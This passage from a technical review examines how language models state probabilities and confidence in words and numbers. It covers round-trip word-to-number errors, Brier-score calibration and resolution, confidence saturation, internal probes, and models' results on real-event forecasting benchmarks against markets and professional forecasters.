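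Those models date from 2024, and nobody seems to have repeated the experiment on models from 2026. In the closest recent test, *Whether LLMs Can Navigate Beliefs and Facts Depends on How You Phrase It*, Nguyen and Salim (2026) gave ten open models, including the Qwen 3.5 family, prompts of the form "I believe that X. Do I believe that X?" The answer is always yes. On average, the models' accuracy was 28 percentage points lower when X was false, and 50 points lower when the verb was "vaguely remember". Telling the models not to check facts raised accuracy on false claims from 48% to 81% for "believe" and three similar verbs. The interference therefore persists in newer models, at least open ones, but much of it seems to come from misunderstanding the question. Nobody has tested whether the same instruction would make the numbers that models attach to words more stable.

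Factors other than belief also affect these readings. In *Large Language Models and Communication of Medical Probabilities*, Jackson, Andreadis and Ancker (2025) put patients' questions about ten terms to four chatbots. A more serious illness or an anxious tone significantly changed the readings for 33 of the 40 combinations of chatbot and term. For mild conditions and calm questions, "possible" averaged 30%, but the figure was 14% for Grok 2.0 and 56% for Gemini 2.0. Petridis and colleagues tested words without context, so the tidy scale they found is probably the best case.

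### From number to word and back

Petridis and colleagues tested how well language models preserve a probability when they put it into words. They gave each model a random whole number from 0 to 100 and asked for the word or short phrase that best described it as a probability. In a separate query, they showed the model its own phrase and asked for a number. The difference between the two numbers is the round-trip error. If a model turned 83 into "very likely" and "very likely" into 88, the error would be 5 points. Each model made 150 round trips, covering 26 different starting numbers at least five times each.

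A model that ignored the input and always ended at 50 would have an average error of 25 points, because the starting numbers are anywhere from 0 to 50 points away. An average error above 25 points is therefore worse than always ending at 50.

Even a perfectly consistent model has some error if it uses only a few values. Suppose it uses k values, each in the middle of an equal slice of the scale. Each slice is 100/k points wide, and the numbers in it are on average a quarter of that width from the middle. The smallest possible average error is therefore 25/k points, or 2.8 points for nine values. Petridis and colleagues call this the quantization floor.

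The table shows the results for twelve of the models. The last column is 25 divided by the error, which is the number of equal, perfectly used categories that would produce the same error.

| Model | Distinct values recovered | Floor | Average error | Equivalent categories |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 15 | 1.7 | 4.5 | 5.6 |
| GPT-5 | 17 | 1.5 | 4.6 | 5.4 |
| GPT-5.4 | 9 | 2.8 | 5.0 | 5.0 |
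| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 9 | 2.8 | 6.0 | 4.2 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 15 | 1.7 | 6.6 | 3.8 |
| GPT-5.2 | 13 | 1.9 | 7.2 | 3.5 |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 23 | 1.1 | 8.3 | 3.0 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 14 | 1.8 | 15.0 | 1.7 |
| Gemma4 8B | 20 | 1.3 | 20.7 | 1.2 |
| Qwen-14B | 8 | 3.1 | 26.3 | 1.0 |
| GPT-5.4-nano | 10 | 2.5 | 26.8 | 0.9 |
| Mistral-7B | 8 | 3.1 | 27.0 | 0.9 |

Most leading models had errors of about 4.5 to 7 points. Four small models (the last three in the table and Llama3-8B) had larger errors than a constant answer would. Size seems to matter within families too, since the error rose from 4.6 for GPT-5 to 9.0 for GPT-5.4-mini and 26.8 for GPT-5.4-nano.

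The number of distinct values, which ran from 8 to 23, counts the final numbers rather than the phrases that led to them. Two phrases that both lead to 80 count once, while a single phrase that leads to 70 once and 75 another time counts twice, so inconsistency can inflate the figure. For this reason, GPT-5.4's nine values are better evidence of nine usable levels than Gemma4 8B's 20 values are of 20. Gemma4 8B had an error of almost 21 points and changed its phrase more than any other model when it saw the same number again. GPT-5.4 almost always gave the same phrase for the same number, and its error was closer to its floor than any other model's.

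The error also depends on both choosing a phrase and reading it, while resolution depends only on the choice. Petridis and colleagues trace GPT-5.4-nano's failure to the reading step. When they asked models to explain their readings of single words, this model once put "impossible" at 90%, apparently because it had reversed the scale. It chose phrases about as consistently as most other models did, so a reader with a table matching its phrases to probabilities might get much more information from them than the model does.

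### What a limited vocabulary must cost

The rule for merging categories turns these counts into Brier scores. Suppose the true chances of events are spread evenly from 0 to 1, and a forecaster who knows them divides the scale into k equal categories, with one word for each. The chances inside a category are then spread evenly over a width of 1/k. The variance of an even spread is its width squared, divided by 12. Merging therefore adds

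1/(12k²)

to the Brier score. Without any merging, resolution is 1/12, or 0.083, so the words destroy a share 1/k² of it.

| Categories | Added to the Brier score | Share of resolution lost | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|
| exact chances | 0 | 0 | 0.167 |
| 9 | 0.0010 | 1% | 0.168 |
| 7 | 0.0017 | 2% | 0.168 |
| 3 | 0.009 | 11% | 0.176 |
| 2 | 0.021 | 25% | 0.188 |

Nine well-placed words cost next to nothing, and seven, the number on the official American intelligence scale, cost little more.

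The leading models place their words imperfectly, but their round-trip errors suggest that using words still adds little to the Brier score. The round trip is like a forecaster who knows the true chance expressing it in a word, which a reader then decodes as the model would. In that case, the average squared error of the trip is exactly what the words add to the Brier score. Petridis and colleagues report only absolute errors, but if these are distributed as they would be with categories of equal width, an average error of 4.5 points would add 0.003 and one of 7.2 points would add 0.007. Occasional large errors would raise these figures. Part of the increase comes from misplaced readings, which a table of meanings could correct, so the loss of resolution is smaller than the total.

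Real questions often have chances close to 0 or 1, rather than the even spread assumed for convenience. Near those extremes, a small absolute loss can be large relative to a very good score, as the superforecasters' results showed. In English, "very" and "almost" help somewhat by creating narrower steps towards the ends of the scale.

The leading models therefore have enough words to lose little, and any large loss must come from how they use them. For example, a forecaster with nine words could use two of them to cover 40 percentage points each and the other seven to cover the remaining 20. It would lose 0.011, more than a forecaster with three equal categories.

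### Choosing a word without being given the number

In the round trip the model receives the probability, whereas a forecaster has to work it out first. The evidence is less reassuring when models have to do this, though none of it comes from forecasts of real events.

*An Evaluation of Estimative Uncertainty in Large Language Models* (Tang, Shen and Kejriwal, 2024) tested GPT-4 on small sets of data. In one example, GPT-4 saw the heights of 20 specimens, 12 of them below 99, and had to choose among five expressions, from "almost certainly" to "almost certainly not", for the chance that the next specimen would also be below 99. It did better than random choice. But across questions in which the chance rose step by step, it often kept the same expression throughout, merging different probabilities even though four other expressions were available. GPT-4 is now a very old model, and the result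 may not hold for its successors.

The more recent studies concern confidence in answers. Duan, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *"very likely" Means "uncertain"?*, collected 115 expressions with the meanings people give them, and prompted models to use such expressions while solving school mathematics problems. GPT-4o and DeepSeek-V3.1 used a varied selection, while small Llama models used far fewer, even though their prompts also included a list of expressions.

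A varied set of expressions may still include many for the same level of confidence. Liu and Cohan (2026), in *Can LLMs Use Linguistic Uncertainty Markers to Reliably Reflect Intrinsic Confidence?*, checked this for 13 models, including GPT-5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, on 11 sets of questions. They estimated a model's internal confidence in a sentence by having the model answer the same question repeatedly and counting the new answers that did not contradict the sentence. They then averaged this confidence over all sentences containing a given expression.

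Average confidence differed little between expressions. The standard deviation of these averages was typically 16% of their mean for GPT-5 and 8% for Gemini 3.1 Pro, and no model exceeded 29%. Liu and Cohan point out that confidence in individual sentences generally ranged from 0 to 1, so there were differences to express. But a few unusual sentences can make a range wide, and a model that is nearly always consistent has little variation to express, which may explain part of Gemini's low figure.

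Most models ranked their expressions similarly across sets of questions, but in large part because hedged sentences contrasted with unhedged ones. Without the unhedged sentences, the rank correlation fell from 0.88 to 0.27 for Qwen3-32B and from 0.86 to 0.39 for Gemini 2.5 Flash. Across subjects, a reader can therefore rely on little more than whether these models hedged, which distinguishes little more than two levels of confidence. Even a word that closely tracked a model's internal confidence would separate right answers from wrong ones only as well as that confidence does.

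## Stated confidence in answers: good calibration with little resolution

The most direct evidence of lost resolution comes from questions about facts and mathematics, where the stated confidence is in the model's own answer rather than a future event. Many of these answers have been checked, and a few teams have used them to calculate resolution as well as a calibration score.

### Three measures of confidence in the same answers

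Ghosh, Kumar and Garg (2026), in *Measurement Validity and Representation Dynamics of Confidence Signals in Large Language Models*, audited five small open models from the Qwen2.5 family, with 0.5 to 7 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers that make up a model). They used six sets of 500 questions. Three sets tested factual recall, and three ranged from school arithmetic to hard competition mathematics.

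The researchers compared three measures of confidence. For the verbal measure, a model chose one of five labels: "certain", "fairly confident", "somewhat unsure", "mostly guessing" or "no idea". The researchers gave each label a fixed probability, then adjusted these values to the accuracy observed for each combination of model and question set. The internal measure was a probe, a simple classifier applied to the model's activations (the numbers it computes while processing text) from just before the answer began. The probe learned to predict whether the model's answers to a question would vary, not whether they would be right. For the third measure, agreement, the model answered each question ten times with some randomness, and the researchers measured how far the answers agreed in meaning.

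All three measures were available for 842 test questions, of which the models answered 28% correctly. The last row of the table adds a forecaster who states 28% every time.

| Measure | ECE | Calibration error | Resolution | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Five labels | 0.037 | 0.002 | 0.032 | 0.171 |
| Internal probe | 0.050 | 0.002 | 0.052 | 0.152 |
| Agreement of ten answers | 0.070 | 0.008 | 0.064 | 0.147 |
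| Always the base rate | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.202 |

The labels have the best ECE of the three measures and agreement has the worst, but the Brier score reverses the order. The labels' calibration error is 0.006 lower than agreement's, but their resolution is also lower, by 0.032, which is about five times as much. With a base rate of 28%, the highest possible resolution is 0.202. The labels achieved about 16% of that and agreement 31%.

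ECE also depends on the number of bins, which is arbitrary. The table uses 15. With ten, the probe's ECE falls from 0.050 to 0.034, which almost closes the gap to the labels, although the forecasts are the same.

The models must have been choosing labels that had little to do with whether their answers were right, because the number of labels is unlikely to explain the low resolution. Five equal categories, used perfectly on evenly spread chances, would lose only 4% of the resolution.

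### How the labels came to look calibrated

Suppose a model calls nearly every answer "certain" and 28% of its answers are right. The adjustment moves the value of "certain" to about 28%, so the model now acts like the forecaster who always repeats the base rate. Something close to this happened in the audit, where no label had an adjusted value above 50% in nine of the ten combinations of model and question set that supplied the 842 questions. In those cases, a user who wanted to act only on answers more likely right than wrong would have had none to act on.

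Even the resolution of 0.032 probably overstates how well the labels distinguish between questions, because it pools easy and hard question sets. If a model got 10% of one set right and 46% of another set of the same size, a forecaster who knew only which set each question came from, and stated 10% or 46% accordingly, would have a resolution of 0.18², or 0.032, without distinguishing between questions within either set. Ghosh and colleagues found a sign of this effect. The correlation between the labels and the probe was 0.09 before the adjustment and 0.83 after it, and they attribute most of the rise to differences in difficulty between the sets. Such differences presumably raise the resolution of the probe and agreement too, so within a single set the labels may well have less than half of agreement's resolution.

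The audit covers only one family of models, and the matched questions come from only ten of 30 combinations. Measuring agreement also takes about ten times as much computation as producing a single answer.

### The same model in three formats

Ghosh and colleagues also asked the model to give its confidence as a whole number from 0 to 100. In another format, the model could answer or pass, scoring one point for a right answer, minus two for a wrong one and zero for a pass. If all these formats drew on one stable estimate, a question with a high number should also tend to get a confident label and an answer instead of a pass.

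The researchers had decided in advance that a rank correlation of 0.60 would count as agreement between formats. They found 0.13 between numbers and labels, 0.25 between labels and passing, and −0.07 between numbers and passing. The two correlations involving numbers are weak partly because the numbers hardly varied, since 13,121 of 15,000 were 90 or higher.

But the ceiling does not explain the passes. With these points, the expected score from answering is p − 2(1 − p), where p is the probability of being right. This is positive whenever p is above two thirds, so a model with a 90% chance of being right should always answer. Yet the models passed in 26.8% of the cases where they had stated a confidence of 90 or more.

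### Recalibration leaves the ranking alone

*Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* (Kumaran, Daw and colleagues, 2026) separates the two faults more clearly, using four much larger models. The models answered 1,000 difficult factual questions, each with four possible answers. A second query showed each model the question and its own answer, and the model rated that answer with one of ten phrases, from "no chance" through "less than even" and "likely" to "almost certain". The prompt defined each phrase as a range of ten percentage points.

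For comparison, the researchers calculated a token-based confidence. A language model produces text by assigning probabilities to possible next tokens (words or parts of words), and the token-based confidence is the probability it gave to the number of the option it chose.

The phrases were badly calibrated at first. The researchers then used 1,000 other questions to measure how often answers with each phrase were right, and replaced the phrase's official probability with that frequency. Their method, isotonic regression, also ensures that a more confident phrase never receives a lower value than a less confident one.

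| Model | ECE of phrases, before | ECE of phrases, after | AUROC of phrases | AUROC of token-based confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 27B | 0.241 | 0.018 | 0.53 | 0.63 |
| GPT-4o | 0.266 | 0.001 | 0.55 | 0.75 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 0.159 | 0.032 | 0.56 | 0.68 |
| Qwen3-Next 80B | 0.187 | 0.005 | 0.60 | 0.70 |

Recalibration almost eliminated the calibration error, but the AUROC did not improve because recalibration, like any table that assigns one probability to each phrase, could not separate answers that shared a phrase. GPT-4o is the extreme case, with an ECE of practically zero after recalibration and an AUROC of only 0.55.

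The phrases did, however, help predict which questions the models would decline to answer when later given the option, even after the researchers accounted for token-based confidence. A phrase can therefore be a fair guide to what a model will do next without reliably indicating whether its answer is right.

### Saturation

When a model gives nearly every answer the same high confidence, researchers call this saturation. In *Verbal Confidence Saturation in 3–9B Open-Weight Instruction-Tuned LLMs*, Cacioli (2026) asked seven open models 524 trivia questions and had them state a percentage confidence with each answer. On average, 91.7% of the stated confidences were 95% or higher. Two models never went below 50% in more than 500 answers. AUROC ranged from 0.53 to 0.68.

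Saturation tightly limits resolution. Suppose a model gets 70% of its answers right, and gives 92% of all its answers the same top rating and the other 8% a lower one. In the best case, all the lower-rated answers are wrong. Then 76% of the top-rated answers are right, and resolution is 0.08 × 0.92 × 0.76², or about 0.043. The maximum for a model with this accuracy is 0.21, so even in the best case the model reaches only about a fifth of it, because most of its errors still get the top rating.

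Cacioli hoped that words would work better than numbers and repeated the test with ten phrases much like those in the study by Kumaran and colleagues. The test failed because the prompt asked the models to classify their confidence in "the answer above" before they had given any answer. Five of the seven models then got fewer than 5% of the questions right, compared with 59–76% in the numerical version. Presumably they rated their confidence instead of answering. The test therefore provides little evidence about words, though it shows how easily a prompt can spoil such a measurement.

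Saturation also explains why a model can look very well calibrated on one test and very badly calibrated on another. A model that always says 90% is well calibrated on questions it gets right 90% of the time. *What Single-Prompt Accuracy Misses* (Karmakar and Chatterjee, 2026) tested five models with 3 to 8 billion parameters. On four easier tests, the models' stated confidence was often about as well calibrated as token-based confidence, and sometimes better. On a hard multiple-choice exam, the models got only 16–29% of questions right, but their stated confidence did not fall along with their accuracy and was on average 60 to 78 percentage points too high.

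### What the activations contain

A model's stated confidence might be uninformative because the model has no better information, or because it has that information but doesn't express it in its text. Miao and Ungar (2026) argue for the second explanation in *Closing the Confidence-Faithfulness Gap in Large Language Models*, based on models with 7 to 8 billion parameters from three families.

They treated a model's activations as a point in a space with thousands of dimensions and looked for two directions in it, one along which the model's accuracy on a question (measured over 50 attempts) rises and one along which its stated confidence rises. They found both. In Qwen2.5-7B, the position along the accuracy direction correlated at 0.80 with actual accuracy, even though the prompt had not mentioned confidence. But the two directions were almost perpendicular. Their cosine similarity, which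 is 1 for identical directions and 0 for perpendicular ones, stayed below 0.04 in every layer.

This is weaker evidence than it sounds, because two random directions in a space with so many dimensions are nearly always close to perpendicular, and perpendicular directions can still carry correlated signals. Miao and Ungar therefore also compared ten-dimensional subspaces for accuracy and confidence, and found them about as far apart as random ones. This result still describes only where the signals lie in the network, and doesn't measure how strongly they are correlated across questions.

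Their intervention is more persuasive. They raised or lowered the confidence a model stated by adding a multiple of the confidence direction to its activations. They then used the accuracy probe's output to set that multiple for each question. On mathematics problems, this cut the ECE of Llama-3.1-8B from 0.149 to 0.037 and that of Mistral-7B from 0.351 to 0.033. The probe's information was thus available before the model began to answer, and the model could have stated it.

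*From Hidden States to Stated Confidence* (2026) reports the same contrast using the Brier score for two families of reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. In both families, an internal probe had almost no calibration error and higher resolution than stated confidence.

Two findings count against the idea that a model has privileged knowledge of its own errors. In the audit of Qwen2.5 models, the researchers also trained a classifier on only the words of the question. On factual questions, it usually predicted disagreement between answers as well as the probe did at the layer where the probe first became informative. Probes may therefore be partly detecting that certain kinds of question are hard. And when Kumaran and colleagues trained a probe to predict right answers from the activations of Gemma 3 27B, its AUROC was only 0.59, slightly worse than token-based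 confidence, so there was little unused information to recover on those questions. The resolution a model could gain by stating what its activations contain seems to depend heavily on the questions.

### Small models and minimal prompts

One objection is that most of these models are small and the prompts asked for only a number or label. Cacioli raises this objection about the saturation study and notes that the same models might do better with a richer prompt.

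Small models do saturate badly, but size cannot be the whole explanation, since the four models whose phrases had an AUROC of at most 0.60 included GPT-4o and a DeepSeek model with 671 billion parameters. *Calibrated Confidence Estimation for Tabular Question Answering* (2026) tested five models on questions about tables, and only Gemini 2.5 Flash separated right from wrong answers well, with an AUROC of 0.81. Its average confidence was 89%, compared with 95–99% for the others.

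Different prompts change the numbers. When Karmakar and Chatterjee tried a second phrasing, the amount of overconfidence shifted, but all five models remained overconfident. *Beyond Confidence* (2026) asked models to rate the effort a task required as well as their confidence, and the effort ratings spread over the whole scale, though spread alone shows only sharpness, not resolution.

The best test of the reply is to give a minimal prompt to stronger models. *The Metacognitive Profile Atlas* (Cacioli, 2026) did this with 33 models on 1,500 multiple-choice exam questions. The prompt asked for a letter and a number from 0 to 100, without asking for reasoning first. AUROC was 0.81 for Claude Opus 4.6, 0.77 for Gemini 3.1 Pro and 0.50 for Gemma 3 1B, which is no better than guessing. Some models can therefore give confidence numbers that help separate their right answers from their wrong ones,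 even with a minimal prompt. But GPT-5.4 reached only 0.65, well below the 0.79 of GPT-OSS-20B, a much smaller model from the same company.

### Frontier models in 2026

AUROC can rise without a model getting better at recognising its errors. The atlas traces how newer models handled questions that their predecessors had answered wrongly with a confidence of at least 70. Gemma 4 31B corrected 83% of Gemma 3 27B's confident errors, but its confidence was barely lower on those it still got wrong. AUROC rose from 0.57 to 0.77 mainly because most of the confident errors had disappeared. Claude Opus 4.5 corrected only 35% of Opus 4.1's confident errors, but average confidence on the rest fell from 89 to 81. Opus 4.5 was therefore better at judging its own answers, though 81 is still high for answers that are all wrong.

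High accuracy also limits resolution and makes it harder to measure. Claude Opus 4.6 got 95% of the exam questions right, so its highest possible resolution was 0.047 and its AUROC depends on about 75 errors. *Large Language Models Show Metacognitive Sensitivity in Medical Reasoning* (2026) reports an AUROC of 0.92 for GPT-5, but that figure depends on only six wrong answers out of 108. GPT-5.5 was too accurate for the test to yield a figure.

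Harder questions are more revealing. The benchmark *ConfidenceBench* (ffrench-Constant, Huang and colleagues, 2026) has 200 multiple-choice questions, including 50 that nobody could answer without having been in a particular place at a particular time. Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro tied for the best Brier score among 15 models, at 0.103. Opus used the whole range of confidence and was right more often when it was more confident. Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, which scored 0.367, gave nearly all its answers a confidence either close to 25%, the chance of a lucky guess, or between 80% and 100%.

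The benchmark does not report resolution, but Murphy's decomposition gives a lower limit. Uncertainty minus the Brier score equals resolution minus calibration error, and calibration error cannot be negative. Gemini 3.1 Pro got 82.7% right, so its uncertainty was 0.143 and its resolution at least 0.040, or 28% of the maximum. A human volunteer, who had internet access and one minute per question, got 70.5% right with a Brier score of 0.105, almost the same as the best models. But the volunteer's uncertainty was 0.208, so their resolution was at least 0.103, or at least half of the maximum. Gemini could match that share only if its calibration error were above 0.03. So although the model got more answers right, the person was probably better at telling which of their own answers were right. This comparison covers only one person and one set of questions, and some of the resolution for both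 must come from recognising unanswerable questions.

Newer models have improved further, at least on one visual task. *Frontier vision-language models have overtaken young adults at detecting AI-generated portraits* (2026) compares models tested in June and July 2026. Most of the June models were overconfident, by up to 29 percentage points. GPT-5.6 Sol's average confidence was within 0.1 points of its accuracy, and the best Brier score fell from 0.098 in June to Claude Fable 5's 0.070 in July. The July leaders also separated right from wrong judgements more clearly than any June model. Some of the improvement in the Brier score may reflect greater accuracy, which lowers the uncertainty term.

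Results also remain unstable between formats. Twenty of the models in the atlas had also taken a test in which they could keep or withdraw each answer. How well a model separated right from wrong answers on that test had no correlation with how well its numerical confidence did so in the atlas. The tasks also differed, so format may not be the only cause. Still, the good results for frontier models come from numerical confidence, and Liu and Cohan's findings on GPT-5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro give little reason to expect equally good results from confidence stated in words.

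## Language models forecasting real events: where their scores are lost

When a probability concerns a future event instead of a model's own answer, researchers can compare people and AI systems directly, because both face the same outcomes. The two now score about equally well. The forecasting platform Metaculus runs tournaments in which professional forecasters and AI systems, called bots, answer the same questions. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) reports that a team of ten professionals beat a team of the ten best bots by 0.26 points per question. The p-value was 0.935, so two equally good teams would differ by at least this much about 94% of the time.

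The points come from a logarithmic score, which is 100 times the natural logarithm of a ratio: the probability the bots gave the actual outcome, whether "yes" or "no", divided by the probability the professionals gave it. A score of −0.26 therefore means the bots typically gave the actual outcome a probability 0.26% lower, in relative terms, than the professionals did. In the second quarter of 2025 the score had been −20.03, which means the bots' probability was typically about 18% lower.

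A tie on this score does not rule out real differences. In spring 2026 the bots scored −1.25 on 99 questions, and Metaculus gave a 95% confidence interval from −4.87 to 2.37. A team that answered 40% or 60% at random on questions with even chances would score about −2 against a team that always answered 50%, which is well inside that interval. In the summer, four of the ten individual professionals also beat every bot.

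The other main comparison is ForecastBench, which ranks AI systems against superforecasters. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench*, systems from Cassi AI, xAI and Google DeepMind are statistically indistinguishable from the superforecasters. Cassi's system ranks above them on questions taken from prediction markets, where people bet on events. But the superforecasters last made forecasts for the benchmark in 2024, so the comparison relies on a statistical extrapolation that becomes less reliable with time.

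Good Judgment, which sells superforecasters' predictions and so has an interest in the matter, disputes the result. In *Not So Fast*, the company argues that some of the market questions, such as whether July 2026 would be the warmest July on record, can be answered just by looking at the data. It also asks whether the leading systems forecast independently or largely repackage market prices. A system that copies a market's price has exactly the market's resolution.

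Most of the top forecasting systems are specialised ones that search for news and combine several models. Alexander (2026) estimates in *The AI Forecasting Agenda* that general models such as ChatGPT and Claude are about six months behind them.

### Scores that combine calibration and resolution

Neither the spring report from Metaculus nor the parity report from the Forecasting Research Institute splits accuracy into calibration and resolution, so their scores don't show which of the two a system needs to improve. A system that separates events that happen from those that don't, but states poorly calibrated probabilities, could get the same score as a well-calibrated system that barely separates them.

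Metaculus examined resolution and calibration separately in an earlier tournament, in the third quarter of 2024, when the bots trailed the professionals by 11.3 points. To assess resolution, Liptay (2024), in *Can AI Outpredict Humans?*, compared the average forecast on questions that settled as "yes" with the average on those that settled as "no". The gap was 36 percentage points for the professionals and 21 for the bots. The bots were also miscalibrated, since events they put at 29% happened only 12% of the time.

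Liptay concludes from the smaller gap that the bots knew less. This inference is sound for a calibrated forecaster, whose gap equals resolution divided by uncertainty, so that 36 points would mean 36% of the highest possible resolution. If the forecaster is miscalibrated, the gap also depends on how far the forecasts are from 50%. In the earlier example with four groups of questions, the exact forecasts produce a gap of 40 points and the timid ones a gap of 10, although both have the same resolution. The bots stayed closer to 50% than the professionals, so part of their shortfall may have been timidity, which recalibration can correct.

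Newer evaluations often report expected calibration error (ECE) alongside the Brier score. *LLM-as-a-Prophet* (Yang, Mahns and colleagues, 2025) tested 23 models on 1,367 events from the prediction market Kalshi, about three quarters of them in sport. Every model received the same news and the current market prices. The table compares three of the models with a forecaster who repeats the market price.

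| Forecaster | ECE | Brier score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 0.042 | 0.184 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0.041 | 0.194 |
| Llama-4-Scout | 0.060 | 0.219 |
| Market price | 0.069 | 0.187 |

Llama-4-Scout had a better ECE than the market, but its Brier score was 0.032 worse. If the gaps between forecast and frequency were about equal in all bins, Murphy's calibration error would be the square of the ECE, or roughly 0.004 for the model and 0.005 for the market. The market's advantage would then come entirely from resolution. This is only an estimate, because uneven gaps would make the calibration errors larger, and because Yang and colleagues average the Brier score event by event, while their formula for ECE pools all the individual bets.

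### Claude Opus on settled Polymarket questions

Li, Li and Cong (2026), in *Can LLMs Predict the Future?*, decompose models' scores on real events. They drew 3,000 settled yes-or-no questions from Polymarket, another prediction market, on subjects from cryptocurrency to the weather. Six models had to give a probability for each question from its text alone. They could not search for anything or see the market price.

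Half of the questions had settled by the end of 2024, so their outcomes could have been in the Claude models' training data. The other half settled on or after 30 June 2025. The researchers decomposed Claude Opus's scores on both halves.

| | Settled by end of 2024 | Settled from 30 June 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Calibration error | 0.023 | 0.012 |
| Resolution | 0.048 | 0.034 |
| Uncertainty | 0.233 | 0.215 |
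| Brier score | 0.207 | 0.193 |

On the later events, Opus improved on the base rate by only 0.022. Perfect recalibration would remove the calibration error of 0.012 and lower the Brier score from 0.193 to 0.181. Adjusting the numbers further could not lower the score unless it changed which questions were grouped together.

The remaining 0.181 is uncertainty minus resolution. Part of it is chance that no forecaster could have foreseen, and part is resolution that a better-informed forecaster would have had. Murphy's decomposition cannot separate these parts. Resolution was 16% of its maximum of 0.215, but reaching the maximum would require knowing every outcome in advance, so Polymarket's prices would be a better target. If the prices had a resolution of 0.10 on the same questions, for example, at least 0.066 of the 0.181 would be avoidable. Li and colleagues did not make this comparison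 and list this as a limitation.

The decomposition also explains why Opus had a better Brier score on the later events, which it could not have read about, than on the earlier ones, which it might have. Its calibration error was smaller, and the later questions were less evenly balanced between "yes" and "no", which lowered the uncertainty term. Its resolution was lower on the later events, so the better score does not mean that Opus was better at forecasting the unknown future.

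Li and colleagues do not say which Opus version's score they decomposed. Opus 4.1 scored 0.183 on the later events and Opus 4.6 scored 0.192, so the figures probably belong to Opus 4.6. Its training data ran until August 2025, two months past the start of the later period, but this overlap affects only about 50 of the 1,501 questions. The overlap is larger for Claude Sonnet 4.6, whose training data ran until January 2026. More than 40% of its supposedly unseen events had settled by then.

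Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model and the weakest in the study, lost more to miscalibration than Opus did. It scored 0.234 on the later events, 0.018 worse than a forecaster who always states the base rate, so its calibration error exceeded its resolution by 0.018. Recalibration alone would therefore have improved its score by at least 0.018, and possibly much more, compared with at most 0.012 for Opus.

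None of the newer or more expensive Claude models did significantly better than the older or cheaper ones. Opus 4.6 was slightly worse than Opus 4.1, by 0.009 on the same questions. This is consistent with the progress in the tournaments, because the bots there can look things up. A model that knows nothing about the months since its training ended can hardly tell apart events that depend on those months, however well it reasons.

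### What access to information adds

If missing information limits resolution, models that can search should do better, and the improvement should grow as news arrives. *Forecast-Dojo* (Ye, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested this by replaying past events in an environment containing 18.8 million dated news articles. On several dates before each event was decided, a model could run calculations and could search and read only the articles published by then.

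The researchers tested 12 models on 230 events from spring 2026. Research tools improved the Brier score of all 12. With the tools, the average score fell from 0.670 in the first third of an event's life to 0.606 in the last third, whereas without them it stayed flat. Most of the improvement came at dates when the models had found more new evidence. (The scores are high because most questions had more than two possible answers and the errors are summed over all of them, so they are not comparable with Polymarket scores for yes-or-no questions.)

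Ye and colleagues do not separate calibration from resolution in this comparison, but the gains follow the news so closely that better calibration alone probably doesn't explain them. More likely, the models learned which events had become more probable, which raises resolution.

Even with the tools, every model did worse than the market, which scored 0.498 against 0.546 for the best model. The choice of questions probably favoured the models, because the researchers removed events that the market had already forecast correctly with near certainty. This excluded many of the market's best forecasts but kept the ones that were confident and wrong.

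Yang and colleagues found the same order in a smaller test with 100 events. Models forecast best when they had both news and market prices, and worst when they had neither. The evidence from tournaments is weaker. Metaculus ran eleven bots that used the same model, DeepSeek-R1, with different research methods. The bot that used the news service AskNews scored higher than the one that did no research, but their confidence intervals overlapped. Longer reasoning made a clearer difference. It led to a higher score in all eight pairs of bots that differed only in how long the model reasoned.

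The benchmark *Foresight Arena* is meant to publish the decomposition for agents that can search the web and see market prices. The calibration error and resolution figures in its paper come from a simulation that uses the names of well-known models as placeholders, so they are not evidence about any real model.

The paper's method is still useful. Agents and the market forecast the same questions, so subtracting one Brier score from the other cancels the uncertainty term. An agent's lead over the market then equals its extra resolution plus its reduction in calibration error. Two simulated agents had nearly equal Brier scores, 0.1954 and 0.1960. The first had a resolution of 0.064 and a calibration error of 0.012, while the second had 0.059 and 0.005. If real agents showed this pattern on enough questions, the first would have more to gain from recalibration and the second from better information.

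### How finely models state their numbers

A forecaster can also lose resolution by using too few different numbers. In studies where models state how confident they are in their answers, they repeat a handful of high values. That pattern may not carry over to forecasts of events, since many events are unlikely. Little is known about how often models choose multiples of five or ten when they forecast events.

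Formats differ in how finely they let a model state a probability. Metaculus prompts its own bots for a figure of the form "ZZ%", between 0 and 100, which suggests a whole number. *Foresight Arena* accepts steps of a hundredth of a percentage point, but a model may not have enough information to make use of such fine steps.

Rounding alone barely worsens a forecaster's score. If a forecaster knows the true chances and those chances are spread evenly, rounding to the nearest ten percentage points adds about 0.0008 to the Brier score, and rounding to the nearest five adds 0.0002. The loss matters only if the model gives the same round number to events with very different chances, or if many events are close to 0% or 100%.

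An evaluator can obtain finer numbers by asking for decimals, averaging several runs of the same model, or using the probabilities that the model assigns to different figures while writing its answer. Suppose a model gives a probability of 50% to writing "70", 30% to "75" and 20% to "60" on one question. The average is 69.5. On another question, it gives 50% to "70", 40% to "80" and 10% to "65", and the average is 73.5. The most probable answer is "70" in both cases, so only the averages show the difference. Using these probabilities works less well if the model has already settled on a figure in its reasoning, because the final answer then repeats that figure. In that case, an evaluator has to average over several complete runs.

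Metaculus's own bots make five forecasts per question and submit a combination of them. Combining different bots in small teams also seems to help. In spring 2026, the best bot alone scored −4.51 against the professionals, while teams of two to ten bots scored about −2. Larger teams did worse, and Wilson reports that a team of all 274 bots scored −12.08 in the summer. We can't tell from these scores why small teams do better. Averaging produces finer numbers, but it also cancels random errors and moderates overconfident forecasts, either of which could explain the gain.

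Yang and colleagues also tried different prompts and ways of estimating a model's probability, and reported that calibration stayed stable for most models. That result doesn't show whether any of the methods better separated events that happened from those that didn't. A method could add a decimal place to every forecast and leave the calibration error unchanged, even if the extra digits were only noise.

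No published study appears to have rounded language models' forecasts of real events into word categories, as Friedman and colleagues did with people's forecasts. There also seems to be no study that asks models for both a word and a number on the same future events and compares the resolution of the two. The loss from stating models' event forecasts in words therefore has to be estimated.

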